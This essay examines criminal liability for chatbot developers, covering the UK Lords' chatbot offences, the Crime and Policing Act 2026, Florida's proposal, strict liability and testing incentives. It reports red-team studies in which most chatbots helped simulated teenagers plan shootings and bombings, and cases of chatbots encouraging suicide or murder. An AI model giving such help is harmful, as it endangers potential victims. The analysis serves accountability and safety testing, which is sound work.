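American courts have convicted executives without proof that they knew of an offence. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a drug wholesaler had shipped mislabelled and substandard medicines. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted its president, Joseph Dotterweich. The US Supreme Court upheld the conviction five to four. It accepted that the law could hold an otherwise innocent person liable if they stood "in responsible relation to a public danger".

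*United States v. Park* (1975) applied this to a much larger business. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse, wrote to him about them, and found rats again when they returned. Park said he had left the matter to subordinates he trusted. He was convicted and fined $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

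The punishment can include prison. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg producers whose eggs had spread salmonella, although one judge in the majority stressed that both men had been negligent.

This doctrine applies mainly to food and drugs, and Congress has not extended it to AI. If Congress did, the executive who decides when a chatbot is ready for release would be in much the same position as Park. The comparison is imperfect because nobody yet knows how to make a chatbot that never produces an unlawful output, while a company can clear a warehouse of rats.

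### The chatbot offences in the House of Lords

On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords voted by 203 to 148 to add a clause on chatbots to the Crime and Policing Bill, as Church in Parliament's *Votes* (2026) records. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on children's safety online, had proposed it. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* gives the text, which contained three offences:

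1. creating, supplying or otherwise making available a chatbot that produces listed content;
2. doing so when nobody has assessed the risk that the chatbot will produce such content; and
3. for a provider that has identified such a risk, failing to take steps to mitigate or manage it before making the chatbot publicly available.

The listed content included language promoting terrorism or real-world violence, and advice on tactics or targets for either. It also included content that threatens national security or encourages activity that threatens public safety. The maximum penalty for each offence was five years in prison, a fine or both.

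The Lords also approved clauses covering chatbots that produce illegal content, mislead children into thinking they are human or are dangerously sycophantic. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) explains that, where the user was under 18, the offences also covered pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

The developer in the attack example would face a serious risk of conviction for the first offence, because its chatbot advised a killer on timing and urged him to go ahead. It would not be guilty of the second, because it had assessed the risk by testing the chatbot in long conversations. Its guilt under the third would depend on what it did when the tests showed that the safeguards sometimes failed. The clause would not cover the investor example, since false profit figures do not encourage violence.

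The first offence also covered many outputs that were not otherwise unlawful. A novelist commits no crime by writing a stirring speech for a fictional terrorist, but a chatbot that wrote the same speech might be producing "language promoting" terrorism. The phrase "threatens national security" is even vaguer.

The clause did not state whether the first offence required fault. Because the offence carried a five-year maximum sentence, a court would start from the presumption in *Sweet v Parsley* that fault is required, and might require the supplier to know that the chatbot produced listed content. A prosecutor could answer that the third offence already covered suppliers who knew of a risk, so the first must have been meant for those who did not. That argument is reasonable, but it does not establish the clear implication that English judges expect before they set the presumption aside.

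Requiring knowledge might make little difference to a large developer. The clause would have left a court to decide what the developer must know. If it is enough to know that the chatbot sometimes produces such content, almost every developer would be guilty, because any that tests its chatbot properly will know this. Hardly any would be guilty if the court required knowledge of the particular conversation.

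### Why the Commons rejected them

Kidron argued that existing law left families with nobody to turn to. The police do not treat a chatbot as a person, so they have no perpetrator to pursue, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, has no duty to deal with individual complaints. She cited the death of Sewell Setzer, a boy whose mother, Megan Garcia, had told members of both Houses how a chatbot encouraged him to kill himself. She also cited tests by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight out of ten chatbots would help plan shootings in the US.

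The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act 2023, under which Ofcom regulates social media and search services. In the Commons on 14 April, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, called regulation "a more effective and proportionate tool than the criminal law", according to Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). She said it would reach companies abroad and would cover image generators and talking toys, which Kidron's amendments would miss. One MP objected that the government's approach focused on removing illegal content after the event, and that nobody waits for a plane to crash before thinking about its safety features. The Commons rejected the amendments.

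The Bill returned to the Lords on 16 April. According to Parallel Parliament's *Commons Reasons and Amendments*, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson argued that new offences would leave companies unsure how to comply and could catch people acting in good faith. Kidron replied that the government was offering "process not action", and that Ofcom would have new duties in 2027 at the earliest. She said that since the March vote, a court had sentenced an 18-year-old in Wales to life imprisonment for murdering his mother after getting advice from the chatbot DeepSeek. She asked the Lords to insist on the amendments, and they refused by 121 votes to 115.

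Hanson's point about uncertainty is strong against the first offence, because a developer could not know in advance that its chatbot would never produce the listed content. It is much weaker against the other two, because a developer can carry out a risk assessment and a court can check whether it did.

The minister's claim that the offences "would not apply overseas" also needs qualifying. A foreign company that offers a chatbot to people in Britain is arguably supplying it in Britain, so the offence might well cover it. The practical difficulty would be bringing the company or its managers before a British court. Ofcom can act against foreign services in other ways, such as asking a court for an order blocking access to a website.

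### What Parliament enacted instead

The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, contains no general offence of supplying a dangerous chatbot, but section 248 lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act by regulations. The regulations can address illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences", such as terrorism. They can impose duties on providers, including foreign ones with links to the UK, and let Ofcom enforce those duties.

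This would close a gap in the law. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) explains that the Online Safety Act already covers chatbots that work as search engines, produce pornography or form part of a social media service. The Act generally does not cover images and videos that a chatbot creates without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic. The penalty for breaking the rules can reach 10% of a company's global revenue, which would probably worry a large developer more than most criminal fines. However, the new power covers only illegal content, so it would not apply to a chatbot that lawfully makes a child emotionally dependent on it.

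Parliament did create narrower supply offences. The Act makes it a crime to make or supply "nudification" tools, which turn photographs of people into fake nude images. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026) notes that the Act also has new offences for AI generators of child sexual abuse images, and that both sets of offences apply to individuals as well as companies. These are easier to justify than an offence covering any chatbot that might produce unlawful output, because the harmful use is the tool's purpose.

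The government must report to Parliament on its progress with the chatbot regulations by 31 December 2026, unless it publishes draft regulations first. In a statement on 8 September, the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, promised a law requiring children's phones and tablets to have protections against nude images (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026), which is a separate issue from chatbot regulation. In October, *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a briefing for MPs, still described the Act as applying to search services and services on which users share content.

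### Florida's proposal

On the same day as Nandy's statement, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. His office was already investigating OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting. He argued that prosecutors cannot charge a chatbot but should be able to charge the company that built it and collected the subscription fees.

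Florida's proposal would cover companies that own, control or distribute an AI system, including those with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. According to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, a company found guilty could face heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of its activities in the state.

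"Practical control" resembles the test in *Park* of whether an executive had authority to prevent the violation. It would fit the developer in the attack example, which trained the chatbot and could change its safeguards. But if distributing a system is enough for liability, a furniture shop that puts another company's chatbot on its website could be liable for safeguards it cannot change.

It is unknown whether the proposed offence would impose strict liability. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that Uthmeier's office did not publish the proposal's full text or specify what knowledge, intent or involvement prosecutors would have to prove. If the offence required intent, it would add little to the existing law on accomplices. The proposal needs the legislature's approval, and lawmakers will not consider it before the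 next regular session begins in March 2027 unless there is a special session.

### Ten offences a day

Suppose that people have 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, that one conversation in 10 million contains an unlawful output, and that each such output is a separate offence. The supplier then commits ten offences a day on average, or 3,650 a year. If the outputs occur independently, the chance of a day without an offence is about one in 22,000. To have an even chance of a year without an offence, the supplier would need to cut the rate about 5,000-fold, to one conversation in 53 billion.

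The House of Lords considered a similar problem in *Smedleys v Breed* (1974), where a shopper had found a caterpillar in a tin of peas. It upheld the manufacturer's conviction even though the company had received only four complaints about foreign matter from the 3.5 million tins it canned that season, or about one for every 875,000 tins. The chatbot in this example is more than ten times as reliable as the cannery, but it has more conversations in an hour than the cannery sold tins in a season.

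**Deterrence.** If the supplier were fined £10,000 for each of 3,650 offences a year, it would owe £36.5 million. Halving the rate of unlawful outputs would save it £18.25 million a year, so it would be willing to spend £10 million on doing so. But most conversations are private. If only one unlawful output in 100 were discovered, halving the rate would save £182,500 in fines, and the supplier would have a reason not to search its own records for the rest.

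The incentive also depends on what counts as one offence. Kidron's first offence concerned supplying a chatbot, not each thing it wrote, so a court might treat a year's supply as a single offence. A supplier would then commit one offence whether the chatbot produced one unlawful output or 3,650, and the only reward for improvement would be a lighter sentence.

No prosecutor would bring 3,650 cases a year against one company. English prosecutors must consider whether a case is in the public interest, and Viscount Dilhorne said in *Smedleys* that the authorities did not have to prosecute every breach. Prosecutors would probably choose the outputs that did the most harm and the suppliers that seemed most careless. They would then be selecting defendants by fault, but judging it in private, without having to prove it to a jury. They might also be tempted to pick the most unpopular company.

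Choosing by the number of offences would be no better. A small supplier whose chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day and produces unlawful output in one in 100,000 commits about 37 offences a year. Its chatbot is 100 times more dangerous per conversation than the large supplier's, but the small supplier commits only a hundredth as many offences.

Developers could fairly complain that the only way to comply with a law against producing even one unlawful output is to withdraw the chatbot. Supporters of the law might answer that nobody has a right to sell a product that encourages murder ten times a day. This is a good answer if the product is of little use, but it would also justify banning cars, since every large manufacturer knows that some of its cars will kill people. The complaint applies only to an offence based on the output alone. A developer can comply with a duty to assess the risk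 and take reasonable steps to reduce it, even if ten unlawful outputs a day remain.

### Prevention and proof

The main argument for strict liability is that developers are best able to prevent the harm. They choose the training data, write the safeguards and can test them on millions of conversations, while a victim can do nothing. The LessWrong proposal for no-fault liability rests on the same argument. Under strict liability, a court also doesn't have to decide which safeguards were reasonable.

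Strict liability also gives a developer an incentive that a negligence rule does not. Under a negligence rule, a developer that has taken reasonable care is not liable, however many people use its chatbot. Under strict liability, each new user adds to the expected penalty, so the developer might decide, for example, not to offer the chatbot to teenagers or not to allow very long conversations. But this works well only if the penalty roughly matches the harm. Civil damages match the harm better than a criminal fine does, because a court bases them on the victim's loss.

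A due-diligence defence would also answer the other argument for strict liability, which is that fault is hard to prove because the evidence is scattered through a large company that has good reason to withhold it. With that defence, the company would have to produce its test results or risk conviction. Strict liability also saves less work than it seems to, because a judge will still want to know how careful the company was before passing sentence.

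### Blame

The remaining difference between plain strict liability and an offence with a due-diligence defence is that only plain strict liability convicts a developer that took every reasonable precaution. In the investor example, the company might have checked a large sample of emails every week, found no false statements and had no warning that the system would start making them. Convicting it for the first false email would publicly label it a wrongdoer, even though the most careful company in the industry might have acted no differently.

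People object less to strict liability when the offender is a company and the penalty is a small fine, as in the pea cannery case. Kidron's offences, by contrast, applied to any "person" who created or supplied the chatbot and carried up to five years in prison. On a strict reading, an engineer who had spent a year improving the safeguards would have helped to create the chatbot and could be guilty because those safeguards were imperfect. Limiting a strict offence to companies and to fines would remove the worst of this unfairness.

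### Free speech

In the United States, the Constitution restricts strict liability for words. A Los Angeles ordinance made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a bookshop, even if the bookseller did not know what was in it. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court reversed a bookseller's conviction under the ordinance. The Court reasoned that booksellers who could be jailed for books whose contents they did not know would stock only books they had read, and the public would lose access to many lawful ones. It distinguished cases about impure food, because nothing in the Constitution prevents a legislature from making food sellers "the strictest censors of their merchandise".

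The argument against strict liability seems even stronger at first for a chatbot developer, since nobody could read 100 million conversations a day. A developer liable for every unlawful reply would make its chatbot refuse to discuss whole subjects, such as explosives, extremism and suicide, and users would lose lawful information along with the unlawful. If Florida adopted strict liability for chatbots, OpenAI's lawyers would probably cite *Smith* first.

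The comparison is limited because Smith sold books that other people had written, whereas the developer built the system that writes the replies and can change how it writes. American courts also have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it was. But even if a chatbot has no right to speak, its users have an interest in receiving information, which the Court was chiefly protecting in *Smith*.

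*Smith* also does not require proof of intent. The Court left open what state of mind a legislature must require, and an offence based on recklessness or a failure to assess known risks would be easier to defend than strict liability. British courts would instead ask whether the offence was a proportionate restriction on freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights. A due-diligence defence would make the offence easier to justify.

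### Over-blocking

The loss to lawful users can be large even if the safeguards are good. Suppose the supplier with ten unlawful outputs a day adds a filter that stops nine of them but wrongly blocks one lawful conversation in 1,000. The filter would block about 100,000 lawful conversations a day. Some of the people affected would be novelists or historians who could easily rephrase their requests, but others might be nurses asking about a dangerous dose or people worried about a suicidal friend.

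Many people would accept that trade-off if each of the nine outputs would have encouraged a murder, but hardly anyone would if they were misleading remarks about a company's profits. Strict liability gives the supplier no reason to make this distinction unless the penalties reflect the harm, because the supplier is fined for every unlawful output but not for refusing a lawful request. Competition gives users some protection, since they will leave a chatbot that refuses too much, but it protects them less if every supplier faces the same law.

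### Open-weight models

Strict liability is hardest to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own computers. The developer cannot repair a fault in copies already downloaded or stop a stranger from removing the safeguards. Kidron's words "create, supply, or otherwise make available" could have covered the original developer, the person who altered the model and the website that hosted it. A university group that published a small model might be liable for years afterwards for any unlawful output that copies of the model produced.

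Exempting these models would also be a mistake. A developer that wanted to avoid liability could release its model for download and let other companies run it. Because nobody can recall the copies, care before release matters more than it does for a hosted chatbot. A better rule would judge the developer by the model it released and the alterations it should have expected, which again means assessing the risk instead of waiting for an unlawful output.

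### Punishing the risk instead

Criminal lawyers in continental Europe, where the basic rules come from codes rather than case law, often approach dangerous technology through two other ideas, which *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* (Sachoulidou, 2024) compares.

The first is permissible risk. Cars and power stations harm people even when everyone takes proper care, but society accepts the remaining risk because of their benefits. On this view, a developer that follows the state of the art is not criminally liable for the rare unlawful output that its safeguards miss. The law should withdraw this protection if the accepted precautions turn out not to work. Sachoulidou suggests that manufacturers might also have a duty to monitor their systems after selling them.

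The drawback is that victims have to put up with some harm, and someone has to decide how much. Sachoulidou thinks this is particularly hard for AI because its risks are not yet as familiar as those of cars. A percentage alone will not settle it, because the number of uses and the type of output also matter. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez thought that one false statement in 10,000 uses might be acceptable, but at 100 million conversations a day that rate would produce 10,000 false statements daily, and nobody would accept the same rate for encouragement to murder.

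The second idea is an endangerment offence, which punishes someone for creating a danger whether or not any harm follows. A drunk driver, for example, is guilty even on an empty road. Sachoulidou considers an offence of releasing an AI system with unlimited capacity to learn and without sufficient safeguards. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the release caused a particular harm, and proving this is the main obstacle to a manslaughter charge in the attack example.

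Kidron's second and third offences were endangerment offences of this type, because a supplier could commit them before its chatbot had produced anything unlawful. They would have been fairer than the first, and probably more useful. Under them, the supplier with ten unlawful outputs a day would be innocent if it had assessed the risk and taken serious steps to reduce it, while a supplier that skipped the assessment would be guilty even if its chatbot had produced nothing unlawful. The third offence would still have needed tighter wording, since a supplier could claim to have met its requirement to "take steps" by doing very little.

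Sachoulidou warns that endangerment offences can slow down useful research and criminalise matters that regulators could handle. Such offences also require lawmakers to define a sufficient safeguard. Sachoulidou doubts that most EU governments have the expertise to draft one, because their countries do not develop AI systems themselves. The EU, meanwhile, has only limited power to legislate on criminal law. Sachoulidou nevertheless prefers regulation to leaving the courts to stretch older offences. A regulator could define a sufficient safeguard and update the definition more easily than a legislature could amend a criminal statute.

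## What each rule would require of a developer's safety work

Suppose the developer in the attack example is preparing its next chatbot. How it assesses, tests and monitors the chatbot will depend partly on the criminal law it expects to face. The table compares aggregation of knowledge, the draft failure-to-prevent offence for AI outputs, and strict liability, with no due-diligence defence, for supplying the chatbot.

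| Stage | Aggregation of knowledge | Failure-to-prevent offence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every risk written down becomes something the company knows; a missing assessment has no effect | A missing assessment nearly always defeats the defence | No effect unless it leads to fewer unlawful outputs |
| Testing before release | Finding a fault and releasing anyway counts against the company; not testing does not | Testing that matches the danger supports the defence | Only the repairs that follow matter |
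| Release decision | What testers knew counts even if the person who approved the release did not know it | A named person who saw the results and gave reasons supports the defence | Any release can lead to conviction, however careful |
| Monitoring of use | Reading about a danger and doing nothing counts against the company | Monitoring and quick action support the defence | Stopping an output in time helps; finding an old one reveals an offence |
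| Incident reports | A report counts once any employee has read it | Repairing the fault helps; ignoring the report is hard to defend | A report may reveal an offence that nobody can now undo |
| Records | Mostly evidence for the prosecution | Mostly evidence for the defence | Relevant mainly to the number of offences and the sentence |

Aggregation matters mainly for offences that require only knowledge of certain facts, so it would still not make the developer guilty of encouraging a particular murder.

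### From risk assessment to release

A risk assessment sets out who might misuse the chatbot, how, and how likely that is. Under aggregation, a cautious lawyer might advise staff to write it as vaguely as possible, because a sentence like "the model encourages one in 200 would-be attackers" is close to an admission. "The model may occasionally produce unexpected content" would mean little to a jury, but it is also useless to the engineers who have to fix the problem. Under the draft offence, the lawyer would advise staff to be specific, because the company must prove that its procedures were reasonable and could not use a vague assessment to show why it chose them.

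How much a developer tests matters as much as whether it tests at all. If the chatbot encourages one would-be attacker in 200, a test of 20 conversations has a 90% chance of finding nothing (0.995²⁰), but a test of 600 has only a 5% chance (0.995⁶⁰⁰). A developer that prefers not to know could run the small test and truthfully report that the chatbot had passed. Under the draft offence, a court could ask why the test was so small. Rarer failures require far larger tests. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 test conversations without a failure. Software can run that many, but someone must first check that the software detects failures reliably.

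The executive who approves a release may not have seen the test results. Under section 250, the company may then escape liability because no senior manager knew enough to commit an offence. Aggregation removes this advantage, since the tester's knowledge counts as the company's whether or not anyone passes it on. The draft offence gives the company a reason to show the executive the results and to set a maximum failure rate before a launch date makes a bad result look acceptable.

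Strict liability requires no such paperwork, but it gives the developer a reason to release the chatbot gradually. If the chatbot would produce ten unlawful outputs a day across all its users, offering it to only 1% of them would reduce that to about one every ten days while the developer looked for faults.

### After release

A knowledge rule is most awkward for a developer during monitoring. When the developer reads a flagged conversation, it goes from knowing generally that some users are dangerous to knowing about a specific one. That specific knowledge is missing from the prosecutors' case in the attack example.

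The British Columbia shooting shows the difficulty. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account without telling the police because its human review "did not identify credible and imminent planning", according to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). OpenAI has since said the account would warrant a referral under its new protocols. The family of a critically wounded child is suing the company, alleging "specific knowledge of the shooter's long-range planning", according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. If OpenAI had never reviewed the account, the family would have much less evidence for that allegation.

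Staff who respond to a dangerous conversation by banning the user or calling the police commit no crime, so a developer should not conclude that it is safer to stop reading conversations.

A user's complaint may be the first sign that a safeguard has failed. WilmerHale advises companies to treat AI errors as a separate category of incident, set clear steps for escalating them and involve lawyers early. Under the draft offence, a developer that had no warning of a weakness might still have had reasonable procedures, but it would struggle to defend the same unlawful output a month after a serious report from a user.

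Companies often have to reconstruct events long afterwards, so WilmerHale also recommends keeping prompts, drafts, edits and approvals. Some records can help both sides. For example, a record that managers were trained on the limits of AI supports the company's claim to have had reasonable procedures. It also makes it harder for a manager to claim to have trusted an AI-written statement, which helps the prosecution prove the fraud on which the company's guilt depends. This conflict would disappear under the draft offence, because the prosecution would not have to prove that any human committed fraud.

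### What reasonable procedures could look like

The Home Office wrote its six principles with human fraud in mind, but each has a plausible counterpart at an AI developer:

1. Top-level commitment: a named executive has the power and the budget to delay a release, and a bonus that does not depend on the launch date.
2. Risk assessment: staff list the unlawful outputs that the system might produce, and revise the list whenever it gains a feature such as memory or internet access.
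3. Proportionate procedures: safeguards are strictest for the gravest outputs, and a developer that will lose control of a model by publishing it does more before release.
4. Due diligence: the developer checks its data suppliers, and the businesses that want to build products on its model.
5. Communication: reviewers learn when to escalate a conversation, testers can take a concern to the board, and deployers receive a list of known weaknesses.
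6. Monitoring and review: staff sample real conversations where privacy law allows, and repeat the release tests after any significant change to the model.

A deployer's work is different. For AI-written statements to the public, WilmerHale recommends that a person check them against the source documents before release, that a senior manager be accountable for the riskier uses, and that contracts let the deployer audit its supplier's tool. The company in the investor example did none of this checking. If it sends too many emails to check them all, it should check a random sample and stop the system when it finds an invented figure.

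Large developers already publish safety frameworks, which could help to prove that their procedures were reasonable. A framework states which dangerous capabilities the developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Because the developer writes it in advance, a court can compare it with what the developer actually did. But these frameworks concentrate on catastrophes such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks, so a company could follow one fully and still have no plan for a user who intends to attack his former workplace.

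A system card, which a developer publishes with a new model, is usually better evidence because it reports tests of that model. However, it is the developer's own account, and the tests may differ from the way people use the finished product. A card that discloses a weakness also proves that the developer knew about it. Under the draft offence, the developer could respond to that proof by showing what it then did about the weakness.

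Outside auditors can supply some of the independence that a company's own documents lack. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the approach as self-regulation. In December the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, which it owns, agreed to the deadlines described in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

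These commitments correspond closely to top-level commitment and to monitoring and review, but they are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. Hiring an auditor proves little until the auditor has reported. The report's value will then depend on whether the auditor could test the model or only read the company's policies, and on whether the company acted on the findings. Under strict liability, a court would consider the audit only at sentencing. If the court instead added up employees' knowledge, it would treat the company as knowing the contents of a critical report from the day it arrived.

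### The incentive not to know

The case against rules based on knowledge can be set out as an argument:

1. Under a knowledge rule, a company is guilty only if its staff knew the relevant facts.
2. A test that finds a fault gives them some of those facts and leaves a record.
3. A company that does not test is less likely to have that knowledge.
4. Testing therefore increases the risk of conviction, unless the company repairs every serious fault it finds.
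5. Repairs cost money, so a company that wants to avoid both conviction and expense has a reason not to test.

Suppose that one new model in ten has a serious fault, that a test always finds it, and that a repair costs £5m. An unrepaired fault has a 20% chance of leading to a prosecution, and a conviction would cost the company £50m. Under a pure knowledge rule, a company that never tests pays nothing, because nobody knew of the fault. A company that tests will repair any fault it finds, since £5m is less than the expected penalty of £10m for releasing the model unrepaired. Testing therefore costs the company an average of £500,000 per model in repairs, plus the price of the test, and does not reduce its risk of conviction.

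Under strict liability, not testing costs £1m on average (10% × 20% × £50m). Testing and repairing costs £500,000 plus the price of the test, so any test that costs less than £500,000 saves the developer money on average. The draft failure-to-prevent offence gives the same result if courts treat a failure to test as unreasonable. Real companies also worry about civil claims, their reputation and the people their products might hurt, so many will test whichever rule applies.

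A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* thought this incentive especially important while there is no settled standard of careful conduct, because the industry most needs information about risks. The argument is strongest for testing before release, since even strict liability gives a supplier a reason not to search old conversations.

Because aggregation counts any tester's knowledge as the company's, the company can no longer protect itself by keeping bad results from senior managers. This removes a reason for internal secrecy, but it also strengthens the incentive not to test, since the company can avoid knowledge only if nobody runs the test.

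The usual reply is the doctrine of **wilful blindness**, under which someone who cancels a series of tests because the early results look bad may count as knowing what the rest would have shown. Another commenter on the no-fault proposal imagined a model that hacked its operators' enemies, where the operators had heard rumours about it but "carefully avoided knowing too much". The doctrine was made for such operators, but it does not cover a company that never set up a testing programme and never gave the matter much thought.

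Parliament has used a wider test for tools made to produce child sexual abuse images. Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which is not yet in force, a person who supplies such a tool has a defence if they prove that they "did not know, and did not have cause to suspect" what it was. The defence fails if the supplier had cause to suspect, for example because it had received many complaints, even if it never read them. A similar clause in other AI offences would remove much of the advantage developers gain by not looking for problems.

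**A duty to test** deals with the problem more directly, because a company that doesn't test breaks the law regardless of what it knew. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to document the results. The duty needs to be detailed, because a developer could satisfy a bare requirement to test for encouragement of violence by running 20 conversations, which would probably find nothing.

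**Legal privilege** gives companies only limited protection if they have their lawyers commission the tests and then refuse to hand over the results. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers but not the underlying facts, so a prosecutor could still ask a tester how often the chatbot failed. English law protects documents that a company creates mainly for litigation it reasonably expects, and records of routine tests before a release will rarely qualify. A company that wants to prove it had reasonable procedures will also have to give up privilege and show the court its tests.

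**Protected disclosure** would let developers report bad test results without creating evidence against themselves. A legislature could stop prosecutors from using a result to prove knowledge if the developer had promptly reported it to a regulator. American pilots have a similar protection, and can usually avoid a penalty if they report an unintentional breach of the aviation rules to a confidential scheme within ten days. A developer's protection should end if it then releases the model without dealing with the fault. Otherwise, developers could use a report to shield themselves while taking a known risk. In Britain, "protected disclosure" is also the older legal term for whistleblowing. Employment law there protects workers who report a suspected crime or danger through the proper channels, so a company that plans to hide a bad result has to consider that the tester might report it.

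### When the test itself is a crime

Some tests are risky because running them may itself be a crime. The obvious way to find out whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse images is to ask it for one, but if it produces one, the tester may have committed the crime that the test was meant to prevent. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (2025), the Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they tested for such images. They therefore could not tell when safeguards failed or whether a repair had worked.

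Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State to make regulations giving authorised testers a defence to listed offences. The offences concern child sexual abuse images, extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and written guidance on abusing children. The tester must be investigating whether a technology was made to produce such material or could be used to produce it.

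The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* explains that ministers could attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it and withdraw it. They could also make it an offence, punishable with a fine, for a tester to break the conditions. The government wanted these details in regulations because the technology and the list of suitable testers would change. The power to make the regulations has been in force since 29 June 2026, but the defence was not yet operational in November, according to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026).

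The section permits testing but does not require it, so a developer that would rather not know whether its model can generate child abuse imagery can decline to apply for authorisation. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the section but said testing should be mandatory.

The list also contains no terrorism offences. That is not a problem for most tests in the attack example, because a tester who pretends to plan a murder does not intend one to happen. But a tester who obtains a usable bomb-making guide might have to show a reasonable excuse for having it.

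The United States has no comparable defence. Federal law treats some wholly synthetic images of children as protected speech, but not if they are obscene or show an identifiable child, and obscenity depends partly on community standards. A tester cannot be sure in advance whether an image will be protected. Arkansas exempts testers under state law, but Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* notes that this does not protect them from federal prosecution. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn told the outlet that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs", and called for a narrow federal exemption. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* proposes state safe harbours for good-faith prevention work, which would also leave testers open to federal prosecution.

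According to *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), some American developers avoid such tests altogether, while others test a harmless substitute instead. In one experiment, the researchers trained an image model on pictures of blonde people and separate pictures of people wearing glasses. The model could then produce pictures of blonde people wearing glasses, although its training data contained none. A model might similarly combine innocent pictures of children with adult pornography, so removing illegal images from the training data may not be enough. Experiments like this can reveal how a danger arises, but a model that passes a substitute test may still fail the real one.

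The organisations best placed to help are also limited. Kale and colleagues explain that American reporting hotlines are allowed to hold illegal images but not to generate them, while the police are allowed to do both but often lack the money or expertise to test AI models.

Outside researchers can also breach developers' terms of service, which often forbid attempts to obtain harmful content. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith testing, but such a promise would not bind a prosecutor.

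A court applying the draft failure-to-prevent offence could not expect a developer to break the law, so it would have to ask what lawful precautions were available, such as checking the training data, blocking suspicious requests and scanning finished images. Strict liability would be much harsher, because the developer could be guilty over an output that it had no lawful way to test for. Leaving the model untested does not protect a developer under existing law either. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) warns that providing a generative model can itself expose developers, researchers and company representatives to legal risk, which targeted measures can reduce.

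### How well current safeguards work

Testing whether a chatbot will help plan violence raises fewer legal difficulties, and outsiders have done it. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, working with CNN, published a test of ten popular chatbots. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios in November and December 2025. The scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and the bombing of synagogues. Security Management reports that the prompts contained clues to the user's motives, such as racist or antisemitic language. The researchers analysed 720 responses, according to Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*.

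The ten chatbots gave practical help in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Eight helped more often than not, while Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused most of the time. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI in 97% of responses. Character.AI encouraged violence seven times, once suggesting that the user "use a gun" on the head of a health insurance company.

Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses, which raises the average considerably. If each chatbot gave the same number of responses, the other nine discouraged violence in about 5% of theirs.

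If the test's responses were split equally, each chatbot gave only 72, so the gap between 97% and 100% is about two responses. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. The test also counted a wide range of answers as "help", including maps of a school campus, which anyone might find elsewhere. The researchers chose scenarios designed to reveal failures, so the figures do not show how often real users get such help.

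The test results are a year old. Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the test. A prosecutor would need to repeat the test on the version of the chatbot that a real attacker used.

The comparison between companies is more useful in court than any single percentage. If one developer's chatbot usually discouraged attackers in late 2025, its competitors would find it hard to claim that nobody knew how to build such a safeguard. Publication also makes ignorance less plausible, because a developer that has replied to journalists about someone else's tests can hardly deny knowing about the risk, even if it chose not to run its own.

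On 3 December 2026, a group called Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and several other AI companies to ask for meetings. AsiaOne reports that 21 prosecutors signed the letters, including all five New York City district attorneys. They wrote that many AI platforms "continually neglect to flag or terminate" conversations with clear warning signs.

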